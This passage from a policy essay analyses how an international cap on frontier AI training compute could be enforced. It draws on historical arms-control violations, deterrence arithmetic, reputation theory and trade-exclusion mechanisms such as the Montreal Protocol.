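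If catching the cheat takes seven rounds, the cheat gets 34, and joining is worth 14 to it. Joining is then worth more to the cheat than to the sincere state, so an entry requirement that burdened both equally could not keep out the cheat without also keeping out the sincere state.

Drafters could instead look for entry requirements that burden cheats more than governments that intend to comply, such as the chip declarations and monitored facilities in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A government that planned to stay under the cap would lose some secrecy and convenience, while one that planned a secret training run would lose the hardware it needed. Joining would be weak evidence of an intention to comply if a government could hide enough chips to train a model anyway, so inspectors would need a good independent estimate of how many chips each government had.

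Even when joining requires a government to make sacrifices, its decision is evidence only of what it intended at the time. Von Stein concludes that Article VIII did little to constrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign had changed. For AI, those conditions could change with an election, a new leader or a technical advance that made cheating more rewarding. Refusal to join is harder to interpret. A government might stay out because it plans to race or because it expects its rival to cheat.

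## How often arms control treaties are broken deliberately and in secret

Chayes and Chayes believe that governments only occasionally break a treaty on purpose. Arms control is a hard test of this view, because a state that secretly keeps a banned weapon may gain a large advantage over a rival that has given up its own. Arms control treaties are also the agreements most like a compute cap between two rivals. Even in arms control, the Chayeses thought that the Soviet Union had an arguable defence to every American charge except the one about the radar at Krasnoyarsk. But other cases, before and since, are hard to explain as mistakes or disagreements.

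### Warships heavier than announced

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and a cruiser 10,000. The treaty had no inspectors, so each navy largely had to trust the figures the others announced.

Some of those figures were false. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The British reportedly learned that the Gorizia was overweight when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. When American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics discouraged them from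 responding.

The most dramatic example that Downs and colleagues give is the Japanese battleship Yamato. Japan deceived the other navies about the ship, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced and carried eighteen-inch guns instead of sixteen-inch ones. But Japan did not breach this naval treaty by building her, because it had given notice in 1934 that it would leave, the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and work on the hull began in November 1937.

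The American case is less clear. The treaty allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the Lexington and the Saratoga displaced nearly 36,000. The US Navy relied on another clause, which allowed an extra 3,000 tons on existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. It was doubtful whether this clause covered the carriers, so the Navy probably chose a convenient reading of an unclear text. The treaty also left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it hard to say what Japan could build on its Pacific islands, though the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers was clear.

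### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and joined it while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, did much of the work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

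In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

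Neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain this violation. The line between defensive and offensive biological research is often unclear, but a government unsure of the rule would hardly have disguised a whole industry as civilian. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had believed the United States was cheating too. Since the early 1980s, Washington had accused Moscow of violating the convention, so at least one of the American allegations that the Chayeses considered arguable was true.

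### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors, and it takes years to build, so a state that already had one could deploy a national missile defence much faster. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Soviet territory.

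The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. It may have chosen the site partly to save money, since a lawful site in the far north would have meant building on frozen ground. Chayes and Chayes also mention speculation that Moscow had been testing the limits of the rule. It had earlier built radars of another type as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, and some observers thought that American silence about these had encouraged it to go further.

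### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all its nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Through the 1980s the agency regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying several ways of enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on a site the inspectors were visiting.

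Iraq's secret nuclear programme lasted about ten years before the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, a team photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq soon admitted to the enrichment work, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the programme. The IAEA's members later agreed on a stronger form of inspection that also covers undeclared sites.

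### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections were unusually intrusive. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The treaty ended these inspections in 2001, although the ban was permanent.

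American intelligence officials say that Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed a state to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to the officials, Russia fired the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

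The United States publicly accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia said that the missile in question, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but sixteen days after the treaty ended it tested a land-based cruise missile from a similar launcher, which gave the complaint some support. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but if its officials are right, the range that Russia gave was false.

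### The cases compared

| Case | Duty | What the state did | Time hidden | How others found out | What followed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Keep each ship below a set weight | Japan and Italy built overweight cruisers; the US built overweight carriers | Often for years | Intelligence and a repair visit | Little response; the treaty expired in 1936 | Intent for the cruisers, a convenient reading for the carriers |
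| Soviet biological weapons | Have no such weapons | Ran a large secret programme | About 14 years, despite earlier suspicion | A defector | Admission in 1992 | Intent |
| Krasnoyarsk | Build early-warning radars at the border, facing out | Built one far inland | About 4 years | Satellites | Admission in 1989, then dismantling | Intent |
| Iraq | Seek no nuclear weapons; declare nuclear material | Enriched uranium in secret | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | Destruction of the programme | Intent |
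| 9M729 | Have no land-based missiles of intermediate range | Tested and deployed one, according to the US | About 6 years before a public charge | American intelligence | End of the treaty in 2019 | Intent on the American evidence, which Russia disputes |

Incapacity explains none of these breaches, though it may explain why Western governments failed to stop their own companies from supplying Iraq. How long each breach stayed hidden seems to have depended mainly on how easily outsiders could see it. Satellites could photograph a radar the size of a large building before it was finished, but they could not show what a laboratory was growing. A compute cap would probably face both situations, because satellites can easily spot a new data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

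### What happens after detection

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the argument in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*.

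Iklé doubted that world opinion would have much effect, because people forget quickly. He thought that economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on reckless ones, and that the injured state might not want to risk more important policies by insisting on a response. Its military options were to restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests, or to go further and build up its forces until the violator was worse off than before.

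Iklé expected restoration alone to be a weak deterrent. A state that cheats gains if it isn't caught, and if it is, it only returns to where it would have been without a treaty. He summed up the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A compute cap has the same weakness if the other side's only response to a violation is to resume its own training.

A simple formula shows why the response matters as much as the inspections. Suppose that a state gains G from a breach that goes unanswered. Others detect the breach with probability p, and if they detect it, they respond with probability r. A response cancels the gain and imposes a further penalty P. Cheating does not pay if

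P ≥ G(1 − pr)/pr

Suppose that detection is 95 per cent likely. The penalty then has to reach these levels:

| Chance of a response after detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05G |
| 50% | 1.1G |
| 10% | 9.5G |

Even a small penalty deters cheating when inspections are excellent and the other parties always respond to violations they detect. If they respond only one time in ten, the penalty must be almost ten times the gain from cheating, and better inspections barely help.

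The Krasnoyarsk case supports Iklé. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*, note that when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to detect it. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk anyway, apparently expecting a response it could tolerate. Their study, for an American think tank sceptical of arms control, also covers Iraq, North Korea and Germany's evasion of the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty. In those three cases the violator generally cared more about continuing than the other states cared about stopping it. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the terms on Germany.

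### Why the radar came down

Managerialists can draw a more hopeful lesson from Krasnoyarsk. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the radar. The two governments argued about it for six years, sometimes at the highest level, and the treaty remained in force throughout. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach, without the United States going to war, imposing economic sanctions or breaking the treaty in return.

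The order of events suggests that Moscow was responding to the American linkage of the radar to future arms agreements as well as to the argument. For the first four years Soviet officials defended the radar, or offered to give it up only if Washington abandoned plans for new radars in Greenland and Britain. They paused construction in October 1987. The United States signed the INF Treaty that December with the radar still standing, so it did not make every agreement depend on the radar's removal. But in 1988 it said it would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it in September 1989.

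Soviet policy was also changing because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and wanted to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted Reagan's missile-defence programme. An obvious Soviet violation gave Americans who disliked the treaty a good argument against it. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but they accept that Moscow might have resisted for longer if Gorbachev had not come to power.

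The linkage probably helped because Soviet leaders wanted the next treaty. It would have had little effect on a government with no interest in further agreements. The United States also had time to wait, because the radar was unfinished and gave the Soviet Union no military advantage during the dispute. A state that broke a compute cap might finish training its model long before a dispute of this length ended.

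### The breaches that nobody has found

Five cases chosen because they are famous cannot establish how often states cheat, since compliance attracts less attention than cheating. Koch and colleagues concede that their sample may also be skewed, because every case in it involves a violation, but say that arms control agreements no party ever violated are very rare.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and the IAEA's governing board has formally found six of them, about 3 per cent, in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. But most members have never had both the means to build a nuclear weapon and a strong wish for one. If, hypothetically, only twenty had ever been seriously tempted, the same six would make up 30 per cent of them. The rate among tempted states is more relevant to an AI agreement, because the few states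 able to train the most advanced models would also have the most to gain from cheating.

The known cases also leave out every breach that is still secret. This makes the managerial view look stronger than it is, because a government has more reason to hide a deliberate violation than an honest mistake. Luck played a large part in which violations became known. Without the Gulf War, Iraq's programme might have stayed hidden for several more years. Romania's secret plutonium work became known because the government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship reported it. A government that discovers a violation may also keep quiet, for fear that publicity would encourage other states to cheat.

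False accusations, by contrast, make secret violations look more common than they are. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to make the case led many allied governments to distrust American evidence. The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by accusing it of keeping banned weapons, which it turned out not to have. The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years.

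Roberts points out that the United States joined more than thirty arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé's article. Presidents and senators evidently did not think that cheating made such agreements worthless. Roberts also believes that some states made their commitments intending to cheat. Both can be true, because a treaty can be worth having even if one member violates it, as long as the violation does not defeat its purpose.

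### Charges and counter-charges

Most accusations never reach a clear verdict. The U.S. State Department regularly publishes its own list of accusations, including the 2025 edition of *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*. The report reviews American compliance first, then that of other countries. According to the previous edition (U.S. State Department, 2024), the department prepares the report from facts supplied by the intelligence agencies, with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. A party to the treaties therefore both makes the accusations and judges them, and it keeps much of its evidence secret. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges.

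Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States, in its 2025 report, accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia accuses the United States of the same violation, and in 2023 a Russian parliamentary commission reported on laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support.

The charge against Russia deserves more weight than Russia's own complaint. Yeltsin's admission and the testimony of defectors confirm that Moscow once had a large illegal programme. When Russia took its complaint to the UN Security Council in 2022, only China voted with it. But the past programme does not prove that Russia has one now, and outsiders have never been able to inspect its military biological laboratories properly. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a series of mutual visits,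 but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Governments also spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Some disputes end the way managerialists recommend. In the early 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them, although the SALT interim agreement prohibited deliberate concealment. Chayes and Chayes compare this to the Soviet Union's own testing of limits. The two governments settled the matter in SALT II, which expressly banned such shelters. The ban was a good remedy for an unclear rule, and neither side had to give up much to accept it.

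In the more serious cases, however, proof came through events that a treaty's drafters cannot arrange. Leaders who had changed course admitted the existence of the Soviet biological programme and the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and proof of Iraq's programme came after a military defeat.

Parties to a treaty can try to make investigations easier to begin. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have historically been unwilling to demand one when a great power backs the suspect. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual patterns of computation should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A great power could still refuse to let the inspectors in, and the other parties would then have to decide how to respond.

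## Whether reputation and reciprocity can punish a breach

No court or police force can make a great power admit inspectors, but the other parties can still punish a breach. One way is reciprocity, in which they stop keeping their side of the same agreement. A breach can also give a state a reputation for breaking its word, and others may then demand more from it, or refuse to deal with it, when it next wants an agreement.

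### Suspending a treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty in response to a breach, but only if the breach is "material". A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret training run far above a compute cap would almost certainly qualify, but filing a chip declaration a week late would hardly do so.

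If one party to a two-party treaty breaches it, the other may suspend or terminate all or part of it. The rules are stricter when there are more parties, so that one state's breach does not release everyone. The others can suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the violator alone. The exception is a treaty in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", where any of the others may suspend its own obligations altogether. Its drafters had disarmament in mind, but the exception would probably also cover a compute cap, since a government cannot exceed a cap towards one partner while keeping to it towards the rest.

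A state that wants to suspend a treaty must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. Under such a clause, a government that had lost confidence in its partner could leave without having to prove a breach.

International law also allows countermeasures, which are milder. These are ordinarily unlawful acts that a state may take, in proportion to the other side's breach, to bring it back into compliance. In all these cases each government judges for itself, at least at first, whether a breach has happened, so one that no longer wants to keep to a treaty can accuse its partner of a breach as an excuse.

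### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

The best-known strategy of reciprocity, tit-for-tat, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He had invited people to submit programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, a very simple program, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It therefore punishes cheating immediately but stops as soon as the opponent cooperates again.

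Tit-for-tat works badly when players misread each other's moves. Suppose two states follow it in the compute-cap game, and B wrongly concludes that A has cheated. B cheats in the next round, A retaliates in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Each state now gets 4 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3 every round. A second false alarm could leave both cheating in every round and getting 2 each.

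One remedy is for states to ignore some apparent breaches. If each state ignored one in three at random, a false alarm would lead to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. With these payoffs, states would still gain nothing by cheating if they valued later rounds as much as the present one and ignored no more than half of the breaches they saw. But a state that ignored a real training run above the cap might not get another chance to respond.

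### Russia's suspension of New START

In 2023, Russia and the United States had to decide how far to take reciprocity under New START. The treaty, in force since 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and required both to exchange data twice a year and notify each other when weapons moved or changed status.

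Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the US State Department declared that Russia was not complying. Vladimir Putin announced the next month that Russia was suspending the treaty. His government blamed Western hostility and military aid to Ukraine, and accused the United States of wrongly leaving converted launchers and bombers out of its totals. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits on weapons until the treaty expired.

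Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid, but it did not end the treaty or deploy more warheads. It withheld much the same things as Russia. In March 2023 it stopped supplying the twice-yearly data. In June it announced that it would no longer report the location and status of its missiles and launchers or share data from test flights, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. In May it was slightly more generous than tit-for-tat requires, publishing its weapon totals and inviting Russia to do the same, but Russia did not reciprocate.

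Both governments continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and both said they were keeping to New START's limits. The State Department later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times, but without inspections it could not be sure. Silos and submarines are much easier to count from satellite images than the warheads inside a missile.

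The American countermeasures did not achieve their stated aim, because inspections never resumed. Russia had already decided it could do without the information it was losing. The limits lasted better, perhaps because each side had room on its missiles for more warheads and could have matched any large increase by the other. Another possible reason is that neither side wanted a much bigger force in those three years. It is impossible to tell from this case how much each reason mattered.

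New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. On the day the treaty ended, he rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. That arrangement relied on reciprocity, without a legal duty or inspectors to support it.

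### When the punishment is resuming the race

The American response to Russia was fairly safe because withholding data added no warheads to either arsenal. But responding in kind to a breach of a compute cap itself would mean training the models that the agreement was meant to prevent. If both sides had signed because they feared those models, a state that retaliated this way would endanger itself.

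Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, explain why states doubt threats to punish a breach forever. They imagine oil producers who agree to abandon their production limits permanently if anyone exceeds them. One does, and the rest carry out the threat. After a time the violator points out that it has already lost more than it gained, and that continuing hurts everyone. The others have every reason to agree and restore the limits. Since all of them could foresee this, the threat was never believable. With AI there might be less to restore, because a state cannot return the capabilities it gained from a model it has already trained.

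The threat to resume an AI race can still deter a breach in some cases. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an agreement between two rivals that becomes a race once either detects a breach. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning the resulting race exceeds 74 per cent. If victory is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how much governments value winning.

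In this model the injured state has nothing to lose by racing, because defeat is as bad for it as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. Suppose instead that defeat is worth 0.4 and victory still 1.5. The injured state has a 25 per cent chance of winning if it resumes the race and none if it keeps to the cap. The table gives its payoffs from both choices under three invented assumptions about risk, then the violator's payoff if the injured state takes the better one.

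| Risk of catastrophe if only the violator races | Risk if both race | Injured state keeps to the cap | Injured state resumes the race | Violator's payoff (complying is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| 55% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

When the risk is low, as in the top row, a state whose rival has cheated wants to resume the race, so its threat to do so is believable. But the threat is too small to deter, since the violator does not much mind a race.

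In the middle row, most of the danger comes from a second state joining the race, perhaps because close competition makes both sides careless. The injured state does better by not racing, even though it loses, and a violator that knows this can cheat without fear of retaliation. In the bottom row, the risk when both race is also 60 per cent, but the violator creates nearly all of it by racing alone. The injured state then has little to gain from restraint, so its threat to race is believable and large enough to deter.

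A shared danger therefore weakens the threat of retaliation only if retaliating would add much to that danger. Governments would be guessing at these numbers, and their guesses might differ. An injured state in the middle position would do better to choose a penalty that did not require it to race, such as cutting off the violator's access to chips and models.

### What a reputation is worth

Reputation is attractive as a sanction because no one has to do anything dangerous to punish the violator. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that a state with a good record can make more credible promises, so other states will concede more in return for them. After a breach, the state has to concede more to get later agreements. He thinks reputation gives states a reason to comply that stronger interests can outweigh, and says this happens more often in national security than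 in trade.

Observers learn something from a state's conduct only when it surprises them. Iceland would gain no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Suppose others expect a trusted state to keep a promise when it would gain up to 10 by breaking it, and a distrusted state to do so only when it would gain up to 4. If the gain is 7, a trusted state that breaks its word loses reputation, and a distrusted state that keeps its word improves its own. If the gain is 50, everyone expects a breach, so a breach changes nobody's opinion. Russia may have lost little reputation by suspending New START because few Western governments still expected it to cooperate. For AI agreements, the theory has the awkward implication that reputation deters a breach least when the temptation to race is obvious to everyone, though states that foresaw a breach would probably not have signed.

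Reciprocity and reputation also depend on other states knowing whether a state has complied, as Dai (2002) points out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*. Medieval traders knew when a partner had cheated them, but outsiders did not, so merchants relied on private judges to keep and share records of who had cheated. If proof of a secret training run came from spies, third countries might hear only an accusation and a denial. Morse and Pratt (2019) find that governments accused of a breach try to protect their reputations by denying it or calling it an accident, and then by playing down its seriousness or renewing their promise to comply.

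### Separate reputations in separate fields

Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but paid its bills at NATO, and officials in each organisation planned around its payment record there. NATO members fought together against Yugoslavia in 1999 while the United States and the European Union were in a trade dispute over bananas.

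They argue that a breach should lower trust only in agreements that the violator values no more than the one it broke, and that are exposed to the same changes in cost. A recession that leads a government to break one trade agreement could easily lead it to break another, but it gives other states little reason to doubt that government's alliances. On this reasoning, breaching an AI agreement could seriously damage trust in a state's other security agreements, because a state willing to break an agreement it valued highly might break lesser ones under similar pressure. The breach might do little harm to the state's credit with foreign lenders.

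Guzman replies that separate reputations can make the penalty stronger in some fields. If a state's standing in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade breach damages that standing more. This helps an AI agreement only if the parties expect to negotiate further agreements on AI or related security matters. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes another penalty, which does not depend on future treaties. States that break security commitments appear to lack restraint, and other states may start treating them as a threat.

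### Governments that change

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, asks whose reputation a breach damages. The state lasts indefinitely, but the government that decides whether to comply may be out of office when the harm arrives. Suppose a good reputation is worth 2 a year to a state, and a breach would bring a gain of 10 but ruin the reputation for twenty years. The state would lose 40, so it should comply. A government that expects to be out of office in three years counts only 6 of that loss, so it has a reason to cheat. A dictator who fears a coup may have an even shorter horizon than a president facing an election.

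The damage to a country's reputation also depends on what foreign governments blame for the breach. If they blame one administration's views, a newly elected administration can repair the damage quickly, which weakens the punishment. If they blame the country's constitution or its voters, the bad reputation lasts, but no single government can do much to improve it, so each has less reason to try.

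Brewster adds that shutting out a violator defeats the purpose of an agreement that needs everyone to take part, such as one on climate change. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) questions whether reputation can make up for weak reciprocity and retaliation in treaties with many members.

Her most serious objection is that nobody can predict how much a breach will damage a state's reputation. When George W. Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of world trade rules, Guzman's theory was compatible with damage to American credibility in every field or only in a few politically sensitive industries, so it could not explain whichever outcome occurred.

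### A test with American respondents

Experiments can at least measure whether a broken promise changes what people believe. In May 2024 a researcher gave 1,515 American adults a scenario set in the 2030s, in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. A randomly chosen half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. Since everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the groups should come from the broken promise.

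Among respondents told of the earlier commitment, China's average rating was 0.40 points lower, and the share who thought they would believe China was 18 percentage points lower. Japan, an American ally, lost only 0.16 points, and the share who thought they would believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But respondents told of the commitment were not significantly less willing to work with either government. This is a problem for the reputational theory, in which the penalty for a breach is lost cooperation. The respondents were members of the public reading an invented story, and officials with a real agreement at stake might react differently.

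Another pair of surveys supports Downs and Jones. Americans who read that South Korea had broken a treaty on prisoners of war trusted its later promises less, but the effect was weaker when those promises concerned less related subjects. South Koreans expected the damage to spread more widely than it did. A government that shared this mistaken fear might keep a treaty to protect its reputation even though the real penalty for breaking it would be small.

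### Reputation after advanced AI

Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would have no technical means of shutting down one another's AI development, and that the great powers among them would face only minor material pressure to comply. States would then keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI can still gain from trading with each other, but he is uncertain whether they can.

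This uncertainty matters because states protect their reputations so that they can make agreements later. If a government expected AI to make it richer and safer within three years than any partner could, it would be in the same position as the government about to leave office, and would count only 6 of the 40. A government that expected only a modest or temporary lead would care more about its reputation, because it would still need other states to buy its goods, supply its chip factories and believe its promises.

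## Whether excluding violators from shared benefits would work for AI

A state that breaks a compute cap will probably still want to buy chips, rent computing power abroad and use other countries' models. The other parties could deny it all three without resuming the AI race themselves. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that international law is ordinarily enforced by this kind of exclusion.

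### Enforcement by outsiders

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro of Yale Law School answer an old objection that international law isn't really law because it has no police. They think the objection is based only on the modern state, where the legal system's own officials enforce the rules, with physical force if they have to. But a legal system can also leave enforcement to outsiders, who can punish a violator by refusing to cooperate with it. In the Universal Postal Union, for example, a member that fails in its duties can lose its rights. The other members then no longer have to carry its mail, even if the breach did them no harm.

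The simplest kind of outcasting is reciprocity, such as one state refusing landing rights to another's airlines after its own were refused. This fails when a treaty protects something everyone shares, such as human rights, since no state would torture people in response to another state's torture. Hathaway and Shapiro's solution is to attach to the treaty a separate benefit that members can withdraw from violators.

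They also point out that some benefits are easier to take away than others. A boycott works without its target's cooperation, but when a port orders a substandard ship to stay in port, the crew must either obey or be stopped by force. Similarly, suppliers can refuse to deliver next year's chips to a government, but they can't make it switch off the ones it already has.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

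The Montreal Protocol is an elaborate example of excluding violators from shared benefits. A healthier ozone layer protects every country, including those that refuse to join, so the drafters needed a benefit they could reserve for members, and they chose trade.

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. Members also had to list products that contained these chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members. The list came to include refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members dropped the idea of also banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics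 cleaned with CFCs, in 1993 because the cost of detecting tiny traces far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. A non-member could be exempted from the bans if members found that it was keeping to the protocol's limits and had reported its data.

South Korea had good reasons to stay out. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to countries that might soon refuse them, and it joined in 1992. The ban that most threatened those exports never took effect, so the possibility of a penalty may have been enough to persuade it to join.

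The incentive to join also grew as others joined. Suppose joining would cost a state 30 units, and staying out would cost it 1 unit for every trading partner that was a member. The state would do better to stay out if 20 of its trading partners were members, but to join if 40 were, and its joining would raise the cost of staying out for the next state. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, but that these included all the major producers. Ratification became universal in 2009.

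The members also had a reason to carry out their threat. If they had kept trading freely with outsiders, factories could have moved to countries without limits, which would have taken business from members and undone some of their work on the ozone layer. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the bans were credible because they prevented this. He writes that members never had to impose them. Since the import bans were in force from 1990, he presumably means that nearly every country with much trade to lose joined before the bans could hurt it.

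It is hard to say how much the trade limits achieved. The OECD lists other reasons to join, including money, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and clear signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals. Negotiators wanted the limits to attract members and to stop production from moving abroad. Brack notes that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

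The case is also better evidence about recruiting states than about punishing members that cheat. Members can suspend a violator's trading rights, but only after long and deliberately friendly talks with it about how to return to compliance. In 1997 they rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system for the chemicals.

### Four conditions for outcasting

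Outcasting can deter a breach only if the violator wants what it would lose. Hathaway and Shapiro's counterexample is Burma, which was so isolated under military rule that other states had little left to withdraw. Other states must also be able to deny the violator the benefit while keeping it for themselves, and the violator must find it hard to replace.

For exclusion to work, withholding the benefit must also do little harm to the other members. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose members could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Shutting out a large seller would have raised the price of permits, so countries that needed to buy them had a reason to object.

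An AI agreement could offer at least five benefits, and none of them meets all four conditions for a leading AI power.

| Benefit | Valuable to the violator? | Deniable to one state? | Hard to replace? | Cheap to withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Very | Mostly, though smugglers can move chips | For some years, especially the equipment | No, because suppliers lose a large market |
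| Cloud computing | Yes, if the state is short of chips | Yes, if providers check their customers | Only if the state is short of chips | Fairly |
| Access to frontier models | Less so for a state with good models of its own | Partly | Not for a state that is only months behind | Fairly |
| Shared safety research | Uncertain | Not once it is published | Partly | No, because ignorance could endanger everyone |
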